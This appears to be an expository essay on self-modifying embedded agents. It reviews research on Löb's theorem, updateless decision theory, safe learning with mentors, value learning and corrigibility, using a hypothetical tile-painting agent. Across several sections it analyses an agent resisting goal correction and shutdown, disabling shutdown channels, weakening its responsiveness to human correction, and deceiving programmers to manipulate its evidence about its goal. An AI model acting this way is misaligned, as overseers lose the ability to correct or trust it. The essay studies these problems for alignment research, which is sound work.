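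A third way is to change the logic. Löb's theorem depends on the three conditions and the self-referring sentence, so a logic that avoids it must drop or restrict at least one of these. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues that the problem extends far beyond artificial agents, because most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once agents can form self-referring sentences. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the theorem, which it presents as defensible models of human-like knowledge and belief. A designer would still have to show that an agent using one of them could approve a useful upgrade.

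The agent could also give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes heuristic estimators, procedures that estimate a quantity from the arguments found so far and revise the estimate as more arguments arrive. An estimator trusts itself if it raises its estimate of X when told that there is a good argument that X is large, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, and the paper presents such self-trust as plausible. However, new arguments can overturn an estimate, so Cai might approve a successor and find an argument against doing so only after the successor is running.

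### Agents that maximise expected utility

The results on Vingean reflection that Demski and Garrabrant described in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any result above a threshold, whereas Cai maximises expected utility. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that a probabilistic agent would approve its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs for several versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). It defines one stage of an agent as trusting a later stage if the earlier stage, given the opportunity, does not prefer to modify the later one.

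Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses the action that the agent would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what situation it was in. For example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse, because paying would then only lose it $10. But before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average, so an agent that would refuse has a reason to modify itself into one that pays. A UDT agent already pays on heads, so it has no reason to make this change.

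In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, as a table with one action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume "policy fairness": the utility of a policy depends only on how the agent effectively behaves. For every policy that involves self-modification, some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. The two have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The assumption fails in the case of the neighbour who reads Cai's goal unit, because the neighbour rewards Cai for what the unit contains.

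Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this theorem, because an agent that fixes every future action in one enormous calculation never has to trust later choices it cannot foresee. UDT 1.0 is more realistic. It chooses one action at a time while uncertain about the rest of its policy, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other press is red with probability q, then red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is above two-thirds, and might do better by rewiring itself.

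In their strongest result, Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modification, even though the agent knows only that it will choose its later actions by the rule of UDT 1.0, not what those actions will be. The proof assumes that no coordination problems of the red-and-green kind arise. It also assumes that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation and cannot trigger further self-modifications. Demski and colleagues call this restriction severe and expect that it can be relaxed, but they doubt that it can be removed entirely for agents that learn, because such an agent never observes all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

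The agent must also know, or overestimate, how good its best action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. This assumption is almost as demanding as the foresight the theorem was meant to avoid.

The more important assumptions for premise 4 are that self-modifications always work exactly as described and that the hardware, which the model leaves out, runs the software faithfully. The theorem therefore explains why an agent might leave a good decision procedure alone, but it does not help Cai find out whether a new chip computes what the engineers claim.

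Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They suggest building a more realistic version on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for an agent that acts on what it would have wanted beforehand. Demski and colleagues list several further conditions that they conjecture would yield a more realistic theorem, though one "still woefully unrealistic".

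### Agents that make mistakes

An agent that trusts its own reasoning may still reason badly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) adds four kinds of imperfection to the agent in the 2016 model of self-modification. The agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best available, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or too strong a preference for early rewards.

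They measured the loss at step t as the future value still obtainable under the original goal, minus the value the modified agent will obtain. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the most the agent can lose is again 10. The table gives the worst case for an error of ε = 0.01.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice of actions | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
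| Slightly wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 at every step |
| Too much discounting | depends on the correct and actual discount factors | does not grow with time |

Losses can grow if an agent chooses imperfectly, but not if its only error is slightly wrong knowledge. An agent with slightly wrong knowledge still chooses perfectly given its beliefs, so it never installs a successor that it considers worse. An agent that chooses imperfectly may give up as much as ε of value, measured from step 1. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) · δ in that measure, so a total loss far in the future can seem negligible. Stronger discounting makes the decline faster. With γ = 0.5, the worst case reaches the maximum loss by step 9.

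A change can also pass because it does harm only rarely. Suppose a successor does everything wrong if a certain percept arrives at the first step, which has a probability of 0.1%, and otherwise behaves perfectly. With γ = 0.9, the damage would be 9 out of a possible 10, but the expected loss is only 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, within the tolerance of 0.01. Tětek and colleagues use an example of this type, although the printed version attaches the harm to the common percept, which would make the expected loss far exceed the tolerance.

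These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline this badly. The agent also discounts the future in which the losses grow, but those losses matter to people who care about the long run and introduced the discount only to make the agent's calculations manageable. Telling the agent that it is error-prone might not help, because its reasoning about its errors would contain the same errors.

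In the model behind the result for wrong beliefs, the agent can be wrong only about what the environment will do. When it selects a new policy, it gets exactly that policy. The model doesn't cover the case where Cai misunderstands its own wiring and installs something other than what it intended, so the result gives less support for premise 4 than it seems to.

Mistakes of that sort could add up quickly. Suppose each modification has an independent 2% chance of changing Cai's goal without Cai noticing. The original goal then has about a 36% chance of surviving 50 modifications (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Cai gambled knowingly in the ten-pill example, but here it could lose its goal even if it rejects every change it believes would endanger that goal. For a 95% chance of keeping the goal through 50 modifications, the risk per modification has to be about 0.1%.

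This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If there were instead a 2% chance that Cai's checking method had a fatal flaw, and it otherwise caught every error, the goal would survive with at least 98% probability, however many modifications Cai made. In practice, an agent would probably face both kinds of risk.

### Testing changes instead of proving them safe

Software agents already modify themselves, and their designers rely on tests to check the changes. Such an agent usually consists of a language model and a harness, which is the prompts, code and tools around the model. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed agents that rewrite the harness after failed tasks while the model stays fixed. A change that repairs some failures may also make the agent worse at tasks it used to do well, so they asked when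 a test can show that a change is an improvement overall.

Let Z be the share of tasks on which the agent currently fails. L is the contribution of those tasks to its average reward if it adopts the change, and δ is the largest average change, in either direction, that the test allows on the other tasks. Then

gain in average reward ≥ L − (1 − Z) · δ.

For example, suppose an agent fails on 20% of its tasks and a new harness raises its average reward on those tasks by 0.3. This adds L = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to its overall average reward. If its average reward on the other tasks falls by at most δ = 0.05, the overall loss is at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so its overall average reward must rise by at least 0.02. The true values are unknown, so the proposed rule also subtracts a margin for estimation error and accepts the change only if the result is still positive.

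The rule accepts a change whose true gain is below the guaranteed amount with probability at most β. Over a series of changes, the risk of making at least one such error is at most the sum of the individual limits, whether or not the errors are independent. A designer who wants 50 changes with a total risk of at most 5% can therefore set β at 0.1% for each. The rule avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because it does not require a proof that the successor's reasoning is sound.

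The drawback is that improvement eventually stops. If the highest possible reward is 1, δ is 0.05, the failure rate is 10% and the estimation errors add up to 0.02, no further change can pass the rule once the average reward reaches 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.935, although better changes may still exist. A second rule, which uses each candidate's measured losses instead of assuming the largest allowed, can permit further improvement, but smaller gains may need more testing.

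The guarantee covers reward on a fixed distribution of tasks, scored by a rule the agent does not modify. A successor with a different goal would pass if it did the tasks equally well. A flaw that appears after one percept in a thousand would also be hard to catch. If each test has a 0.1% chance of triggering it, 1,000 independent tests have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it.

### Changes that make an agent harder to correct

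Cai and colleagues also constructed a case in which an agent makes one successful change and then can no longer generate any qualifying improvement. Wang and co-authors had described a broader conflict in 2025, the utility–learning tension, in which a change that raises an agent's present performance can destroy the conditions it needs to keep learning.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, set out the argument by dividing a self-modifying agent into five parts:

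- the hypotheses it can represent;
- the algorithm that updates them;
- the procedure that decides which self-modifications to accept;
- its memory and internal state;
- its reward or utility.

Most safety methods work on the last two. An agent that controls the other three can become unable to learn from correction while its utility function stays the same. For example, Cai might delete its hypotheses about paint on lenses to free memory for planning, and turn more tiles grey as a result. If somebody later splashed paint on its lens, Cai could not reach the right explanation, however much evidence it saw.

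Richer hypotheses can also do harm. Wang and colleagues reported in their 2025 paper that general guarantees of learning hold only if a fixed limit applies to the capacity of all the models the agent could reach by modifying itself. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns a family of models can fit. Suppose the designers give Cai 20 examples to teach it which pale tiles count as grey. If Cai's models can draw only a single line between grey and white, the examples largely determine where that line goes, and the lesson applies to the whole grid. If Cai has expanded its models to store a separate verdict for every tile, it can match all 20 examples without changing its verdict on any other tile.

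Wang and colleagues give another example: a learner that responds to both task reward and human correction. It modifies itself so that corrections have less and less weight while reward keeps its full weight. It may keep improving at its task, but the same amount of correction changes it less each time. In a small synthetic study, they found that visible competence could stay nearly the same while the effect of correction weakened. They see an analogue in the known tendency of neural networks to lose the ability to learn during long training, but do not claim to have found the whole pattern in deployed systems.

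An agent that understood such a change might avoid it for Bensinger's reasons. Learning about lenses helps Cai make grey tiles, so Cai should value its ability to learn about them just as it values its sensor. It could still make the change if it misjudged how useful learning would be later, or if its test of the change measured only present performance. But if the designers might later correct the goal itself, by teaching Cai to prefer white tiles, Cai's present preferences give it a reason to become harder to teach. Better foresight would help Cai protect its ability to learn about lenses, but it would also make Cai more likely to resist changes to its goal.

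### Coding agents that edit their own values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested what happens when agents can revise their own stated values. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to improve a program over a series of sessions. In each session, the agent read an instruction file containing a short statement of values, then chose, tested and saved a change to the program. Only what it had saved carried over between sessions.

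The values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which sets openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. The agent was told to prefer bold changes to small adjustments in the openness statement, and to favour proven methods in the conservation statement. The two controls were a sentence saying that the agent had no values and a placebo text of similar length on unrelated topics.

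In the main experiment, the software restored the original values before every session, so the agents could not alter them. Across six coding tasks, agents with openness values scored higher on average than agents with none, and agents with conservation values scored lower. In a follow-up, the agents could edit their values in every session and keep the edits for later sessions. Liang and colleagues ran this version on one task, a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon. They tested each of the six sets of values in ten runs of 15 sessions, and each session lasted up to 30 minutes. The table gives the mean final scores on unseen test cases.

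| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent may edit values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest means fell by about two-thirds, from 60,383 points to 20,391. Openness fell and conservation rose. Both changes were statistically significant, though the rise in conservation only narrowly (p = 0.045). The other four sets showed no detectable change. In a preliminary reading of the revised statements, Liang and colleagues found that most had become highly specific to the task and that they tended to grow to several times their original length.

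The agents' scores moved closer together, but their values may not have, because agents with different values could have reached similar scores by different methods. The result also comes from a single task, and Liang and colleagues did not test whether the revised statements would help on others.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent would protect its goals. The agents' values were written instructions that they had permission to revise, and nobody gave the agents a reason to resist revising them. The instructions also described how to work, while the score that defined success came from a program the agents were not allowed to change. An agent that replaces "prefer bold changes" with advice about polygons is therefore more like a Cai that finds a better way to make grey tiles than one that rewires its goal unit. To test premise 4 directly, an experimenter would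 have to ask an agent to predict how a proposed edit would affect its later choices, make the edit, and compare the choices with the prediction.

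## What programmers must still supply

If Cai can judge most changes to its hardware correctly, its programmers no longer need to write a rule for each one. How much work this saves depends on how many rules they would have had to write and what they must provide instead.

### Counting the rules

Suppose Cai has 50 parts, and each can be in any of four states, including its present one. Covering every change to a single part takes 50 × 3 = 150 rules. There are 1,225 pairs of parts, and each pair can change in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, so changes to two parts take another 11,025 rules. Changes to three parts take 529,200 more. A list of every possible configuration has 4⁵⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰.

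Programmers need the longer lists because the effects of two changes don't always add up. Suppose Cai has two sensors that show it the same picture. Losing either one reduces the number of grey tiles by 2, but losing both reduces it by 80. A programmer who wrote only the single-part rules and added their values would expect a loss of 4. An agent that knows it can see as long as one sensor works can derive all these values from its preference for grey tiles. It can work out the value of a change when the change becomes possible, so it does not store 10³⁰ values.

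This comparison is a little unfair to the programmer, who could replace the whole list with the rule "leave every part as it is", though that rule also forbids repairs and upgrades. The large numbers apply to a programmer who wants the agent to judge each change on its merits.

The causal model takes work too, because the agent must learn it and compute with it. Suppose Cai's output varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 10 tiles. Estimating its average output after a change with a standard error of 1 tile takes 100 trials, so testing all 150 single-part changes takes 15,000 trials, and some of them may break a part permanently. Knowing how the parts are connected would reduce the number of trials. If the parts interacted in no orderly way, however, the model would be as long as the list. It is reasonable to expect a machine that people designed to be regular enough for a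 short model to describe it.

Programmers must still give the agent a prior over physical worlds and bridge hypotheses, a goal, and enough knowledge or supervision to survive while it learns.

### A prior that people can check

Bensinger and his commenters disagreed about how many kinds of world the prior should include. One commenter wanted an AI to be able to consider any hypothesis that an intelligent person can, even that the world consists of ideas. Bensinger replied that an AI might need a narrower range of hypotheses than people have, because designing a prior is harder than reasoning with one. People have to check the prior before they switch the agent on, and stranger hypotheses make this harder. For example, program length is a simple measure of complexity, but it only works for computable worlds. Programmers would need another measure to include uncomputable worlds, or would have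 to judge how badly the agent might do in one if they left them out.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent can recover from a bad prior as long as no true hypothesis has a probability of zero. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the sky is orange, then looks up and sees something 10,000 times more likely if the sky is blue. Its odds change from 99 to 1 in favour of orange to about 100 to 1 in favour of blue. The agent can correct this error just by looking, but if Cai is 99% sure that anvils are harmless, the most direct test is to stand under a falling one, which could destroy Cai before it learns from the result.

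### Mistakes that end the learning

V_V, the commenter who doubted that Bensinger's distinction between Cartesian and embedded agents was fundamental, thought the anvil illustrated a different problem, which is that some mistakes in the real world are permanent. Learning theorists often assume instead that an environment is ergodic, which here means roughly that the agent can always get back to any state it has left. An agent that still has something to learn has an inaccurate model, which can lead to a fatal action whether or not the model includes the agent.

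V_V concluded that the agent needs prior knowledge. People know without having tried it that cutting off a finger would be bad, and V_V believed this knowledge is innate. A machine that has to look after itself would need an equivalent. V_V expected that once the machine had this knowledge, getting it to represent itself would be the easier problem.

Bensinger answered that people avoid death by learning from what happens to others. V_V replied that people have an innate fear of things like cliffs and snakes, and an innate idea that being dead is bad, and then learn what can kill them. Cai would not need the innate idea that death is bad, because its preference for grey tiles already makes death bad in most cases. But it would have to survive until it had seen an anvil fall on another machine, and it could not learn by observation about a danger that had not yet destroyed anything it could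 recognise as similar to itself.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a minimal version of the difficulty, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent knows distinguishes them, so more intelligence would not help. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step for 1,000 steps, an agent that guesses gets 500 on average, while one that knew the answer would get 1,000. To prove that an agent will do well, theorists must therefore assume that it can recover from every error, has prior knowledge, or can get help.

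Persistent exploration makes matters worse. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current situation. This is a weak standard, since an agent in an inescapable trap meets it. Yet Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent that cannot find any way to destroy itself must have lost much of its normal ability to act.

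The proof assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. For any course of action, there is then a computable environment that has matched the real one so far but will give maximal reward forever after the next attempt. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot ignore this possibility, so it has to keep trying everything. If each attempt at some dangerous action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%.

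Cai would not have to explore like this, because an agent that maximises expected utility stops exploring when the likely gain is too small. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent believes there is a 50% chance that this step never comes and a 25% chance that it has already come. Future rewards shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the total is scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, which is better than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, a further attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so it sticks with the first action and may miss a large reward.

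### Pain

Animals get some of their early protection from pain. One of Bensinger's commenters thought that pain, though imperfect, is good enough to train most people out of suicidally stupid behaviour. Cai's designers could put a thermometer in each of its parts and connect each thermometer to an alarm. If a part fails at 100 °C, the alarm sounds at 80 °C, and a fire heats the part by 2 °C per second, Cai has ten seconds to get away. A falling anvil gives no such warning, so pain helps only with damage that builds up gradually. The designers must also choose the sensors and thresholds, which is a form of hand-coding, but 50 thermometers are much easier to specify than 10³⁰ rules.

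Programmers must also decide how Cai should treat the pain alarm. If each second of pain lowers its utility, Cai has a reason to leave the fire but also a reason to cut the alarm's wire, just as a Cai that valued its camera picture had a reason to paint the lens. If Cai treats the alarm only as evidence about its parts, it has a reason to keep the wire intact. But programmers then have to tell it what the alarm means, because Cai can't safely learn by experiment that prolonged pain leads to death.

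### Asking a mentor

A teacher can warn about dangers that no alarm detects. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts, whereas the proposed training of AIXI relies on punishments. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities for the actions it takes. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The agent never sees the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

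Ordinary learning guarantees are too weak here because they limit only the average error. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step has a low average error but a 63% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as tasks get longer. They also want the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

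In general, no agent can achieve both. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. A coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. If the agent asks in only a few sections, it has to guess in the rest and chooses wrongly about 500,000 times in a million steps. Its chance of survival is about e^(−12.5), or 4 in a million, although the mentor is certain to survive. Asking once in every section would solve this case. But for any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero, there is a way of dividing the range that makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough task.

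The result becomes positive if the agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and that family is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalisation in both results. If the agent takes the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own action in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Their agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes actions and limits how often the agent is wrong. The agent takes a proposed action only if it has seen the mentor choose that action in a sufficiently similar situation, which limits how dangerous each error can be. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

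*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. The agent can enter states it can never leave, and nobody resets it. Plaut and colleagues prove that its average reward per step can still approach the mentor's while the rate at which it asks for help falls to zero. They know of no earlier proof of this for infinitely many possible states. The result answers V_V's worry about safe learning, but only for an agent with a competent mentor.

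However, the agent may need its mentor for a long time. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the task. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps bring the bound down to 10% when n = 2. With one number for each of Cai's 50 parts, n = 50, and a million steps bring it down only to 87%. Reaching 10% takes 10¹⁰² steps. An agent might do much better in practice, especially if a few numbers capture most of what matters about its hardware. But for a body with many independent parts, the bound doesn't guarantee that the mentor will have much less work.

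Programmers must also give the agent a way to recognise unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues use the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that judged similarity by size alone would be misled. Hardware often has such thresholds. A chip might work at 84 °C and fail at 86 °C, so similar temperature readings can correspond to very different situations. A causal model of the chip could help the agent identify which differences matter.

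The theorems leave a further gap for an embedded agent because, in their model, the agent's actions cannot change its algorithm or its record of the mentor's answers. For example, an anvil can end the agent's rewards but cannot erase what the agent has learned about anvils.

A mentor can also help an agent without limiting what it achieves. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent, Mentee, which hands control to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. The mentor only has to act and need not recognise every dangerous plan. Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage in complicated environments, where a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because they would never think of it, but fail to see the danger if a machine proposed it.

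### Caution without a mentor

An agent with no mentor can refuse to act in unfamiliar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives the agent a policy that works well in familiar conditions and lets it follow the policy or abstain at each step. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. The policy's reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations, and it is positive in the most familiar one.

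They prove that caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, there are reward functions for which an agent that always acts on the first step has an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting wherever it has learned from experience that the policy does harm. If L is 0.1 and the region has a radius of 50, the loss from a single mistake is less than 5. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step approaches zero.

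Caution cannot help when every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose that L is 1 and the agent faces 1,000 situations, each 1,000 units from the familiar one. The policy may yield 1 every time, so that always abstaining gives up 1,000 in total, or it may yield −999 every time, so that a single attempt loses almost as much. The agent cannot find out which is true without trying the policy.

Programmers must supply a working policy and an action that is always safe. Stopping is a reasonable default for many machines, but not for a robot on the slope of an erupting volcano. Bridge hypotheses could make caution less restrictive, because an agent that knows it resembles other machines can use their experience to extend the range of situations it trusts. But someone still has to tell the agent which action is safe before it has learned this.

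### Errors about hardware and errors about the goal

Bensinger suggested that an agent like Cai could correct itself in novel circumstances and so leave its programmers more room for error. This is plausible for errors about hardware. Suppose the programmers believe that Cai's memory works up to 90 °C, but it starts to fail at 70 °C. A hand-written rule that allows temperatures up to 90 °C will stay wrong until somebody changes it. Cai can read the manufacturer's data or watch a similar machine fail, and it has reason to, because an accurate belief about its memory will help it turn more tiles grey.

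Errors about the goal are different, because Cai has no reason to correct them. Suppose the programmers wanted white tiles but wrote "grey" by mistake. Cai may read their notes and work out what they meant, but learning this fact about the programmers does not give a grey-tile maximiser a reason to make white tiles. Cai has the same reason to prevent the programmers from correcting its goal as to refuse a pill that would make it prefer black tiles. The theorem on goal preservation applies equally to goals that the programmers wrote down wrongly.

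Cai's knowledge of its hardware helps it protect itself, but it also helps it protect a mistake in its goals, because Cai knows which wire the programmers would use to rewrite its goal unit. Adele_L suggested that a Cartesian agent's ignorance might therefore be useful. People could have such an agent design a better version of itself, turn it off, and check the design before building it. Turning it off should be easier because the agent does not understand what that would do. Bensinger was sceptical because he did not think he understood the mistakes of Cartesian agents well enough to stay ahead of them, and he expected such an agent to break before it became very capable. Still, Adele_L's suggestion identifies a drawback of premise 1, since an agent that can represent its hardware can also represent and resist attempts to correct it.

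### Learning the goal from evidence

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed that programmers give the agent a set of possible utility functions and a rule for judging which is correct, a method he called value learning. Let P(h | a) be the probability that action a leads to the history h, and P(U | h) the probability, given that history, that U is the right utility function. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

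Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h),

where the first sum runs over the possible histories and the second over the possible utility functions.

Suppose Cai is 60% sure that its programmers want grey tiles and 40% sure that they want white ones. It has time to make 100 tiles. If it makes grey tiles without asking, it can expect 60 tiles of the right colour. If it asks the programmers first, which takes as long as making 5 tiles, it can expect 95. Cai therefore asks, and if the answer is "white", it makes white tiles. The agent treats a correction as information about what its goal already was, so the correction no longer threatens that goal.

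Programmers who use this method must get the rule P(U | h) right, though they don't have to get the goal right at the start. If the set of utility functions leaves out the one they want, no evidence can lead Cai to it. If the rule gives too much weight to an early, careless remark, Cai may become 99% sure of the wrong colour. Making tiles of that colour at once is then worth an expected 99 tiles, while asking is worth 95, so Cai stops asking.

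The agent may also try to influence the evidence. Suppose the rule treats a signed message from the programmers as conclusive, and 5,000 tiles on the grid are already black. If Cai can trick the programmers into signing a message that says "black", the formula gives that plan a value of 5,000, because it scores each history by the evidence in that history. To prevent this, the rule has to distinguish a freely written message from one obtained by deception. The programmers must again specify details in advance, this time about evidence, and Cai will protect any error in the rule as it would have protected an error in a fixed goal.

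Uncertainty about the goal can also make an agent willing to be switched off. Suppose Cai thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to its programmers. Carrying it out is worth 10 on average. If the programmers will stop the plan exactly when it is bad, letting them decide is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this argument as the off-switch game. Hudson (2026) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that it may fail when people and machine each have only part of the relevant information, and that it applies only to an agent already trying to serve a human's utility function. Such an agent is itself hard to build.

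### Goals that accept correction

An agent is corrigible if it lets its designers correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 and showed how hard it is to write a utility function that makes an agent corrigible. A corrigible agent should shut down when somebody presses a button. It should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor cause them to press it, and any new agents it creates should be corrigible too. Otherwise, it should pursue its ordinary goal.

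Earlier proposals met only some of these requirements. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong designed policies that follow the original goal until a shutdown signal arrives. Hudson points out that their method works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out both the agent and the signal, so it would not work for an embedded agent like Cai. Elliott Thornley proposed agents that compare only histories of equal length, so that they do not give anything up to extend their own existence. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance, and that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

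Hudson's own proposal starts from an ordinary goal and changes how the agent is rewarded. Suppose Cai can turn 10 tiles grey by going to a certain place. On the way, it must cross a tile that has a 50% chance of requesting a shutdown. Cai can first press a button that disables such requests, but this takes as long as turning one tile grey. With its original goal, Cai goes straight there and refuses any request. If the designers forbid refusal, Cai presses the button. If they add a large enough reward for each shutdown, Cai tries to trigger one.

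The transformation lets Cai refuse updates to its goal at no cost, and then rewards it for each action as though it had refused, even when it accepts:

R(s, a_i) = Q(s, a₀) + δ, if i = 1 (accept),

R(s, a_i) = Q(s, a₀), if i = 0 (refuse).

Here, s is the present state, and Q(s, a₀) is the total future utility that the original goal assigns to taking action a₀, refusing updates and continuing to pursue that goal. The bonus δ can be any positive number, and the table uses 0.1.

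| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Cai now goes directly and accepts a shutdown if a request comes. It has no reason to press the button, because it can freely refuse a request, so pressing the button would waste time even if it wanted to avoid shutdown. Nor does it have a reason to cause a request, because it gets the bonus for being ready to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

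The transformed agent is also myopic, meaning it tries to maximise only the reward for its present choice. It receives this reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out. Nothing the action does to Cai's circuits can change the reward for that action, so Cai gains nothing by rewiring its goal unit.

### What the transformation proves and assumes

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if making it immune to updates from designated channels would never change which actions are best. The main theorem is that the transformation gives a corrigible version of any "basic" goal, meaning a goal that does not value the contents of the agent's goal unit for their own sake. Until the first update request arrives, the transformed agent achieves the original goal as well as an agent that still has it. Hudson also proves that the transformed agent has no incentive to resist a designated update that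 interrupts an action.

A related theorem bears on Bensinger's second premise. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, only a goal that rewards the choice itself, regardless of its outcome, can make the agent indifferent to such interruptions. A plain preference for grey tiles is about outcomes, so it does not qualify. In the transformed agent, that preference remains only in the calculation of Q.

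Under this calculation, Cai still has reasons to protect its hardware. Guarding the sensor leads to more grey tiles, so it has a high Q. The calculation also treats Cai's later choices as though they will serve the original goal, so shielding the goal unit from heat has a high Q too. The transformation removes only the incentive to resist changes that come through designated channels. If it works as Hudson intends, designers can keep most of what Bensinger wanted from a world preference without the agent resisting when they correct their mistakes.

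One drawback is that Cai plans as if nobody will ever correct it. Suppose one job will turn 50 tiles grey if Cai finishes it, but ruin 30 existing grey tiles if Cai stops halfway. A safer job will turn 20 tiles grey whatever happens. Even if the engineers have announced that they will shut Cai down during the job, the transformed Cai scores the jobs at 50 and 20. It starts the first, accepts the shutdown and leaves the damage behind. Hudson relies on the original goal to ensure that a shutdown does no harm. Because the calculation of Q leaves out accepted shutdowns, that goal would have to reward Cai for keeping its work safe at every step.

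The guarantee of equal performance assumes that an action has the same effects on the world whatever goal the agent has. The neighbour who reads Cai's goal unit breaks this assumption too, though Hudson expects people to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent. The proof of corrigibility also assumes that blocking an update sets the agent back in some way. If Cai could disable the shutdown signal without losing any time, it would have no reason to avoid doing so. Designers must build the channel so that interfering with it sets Cai back at least slightly.

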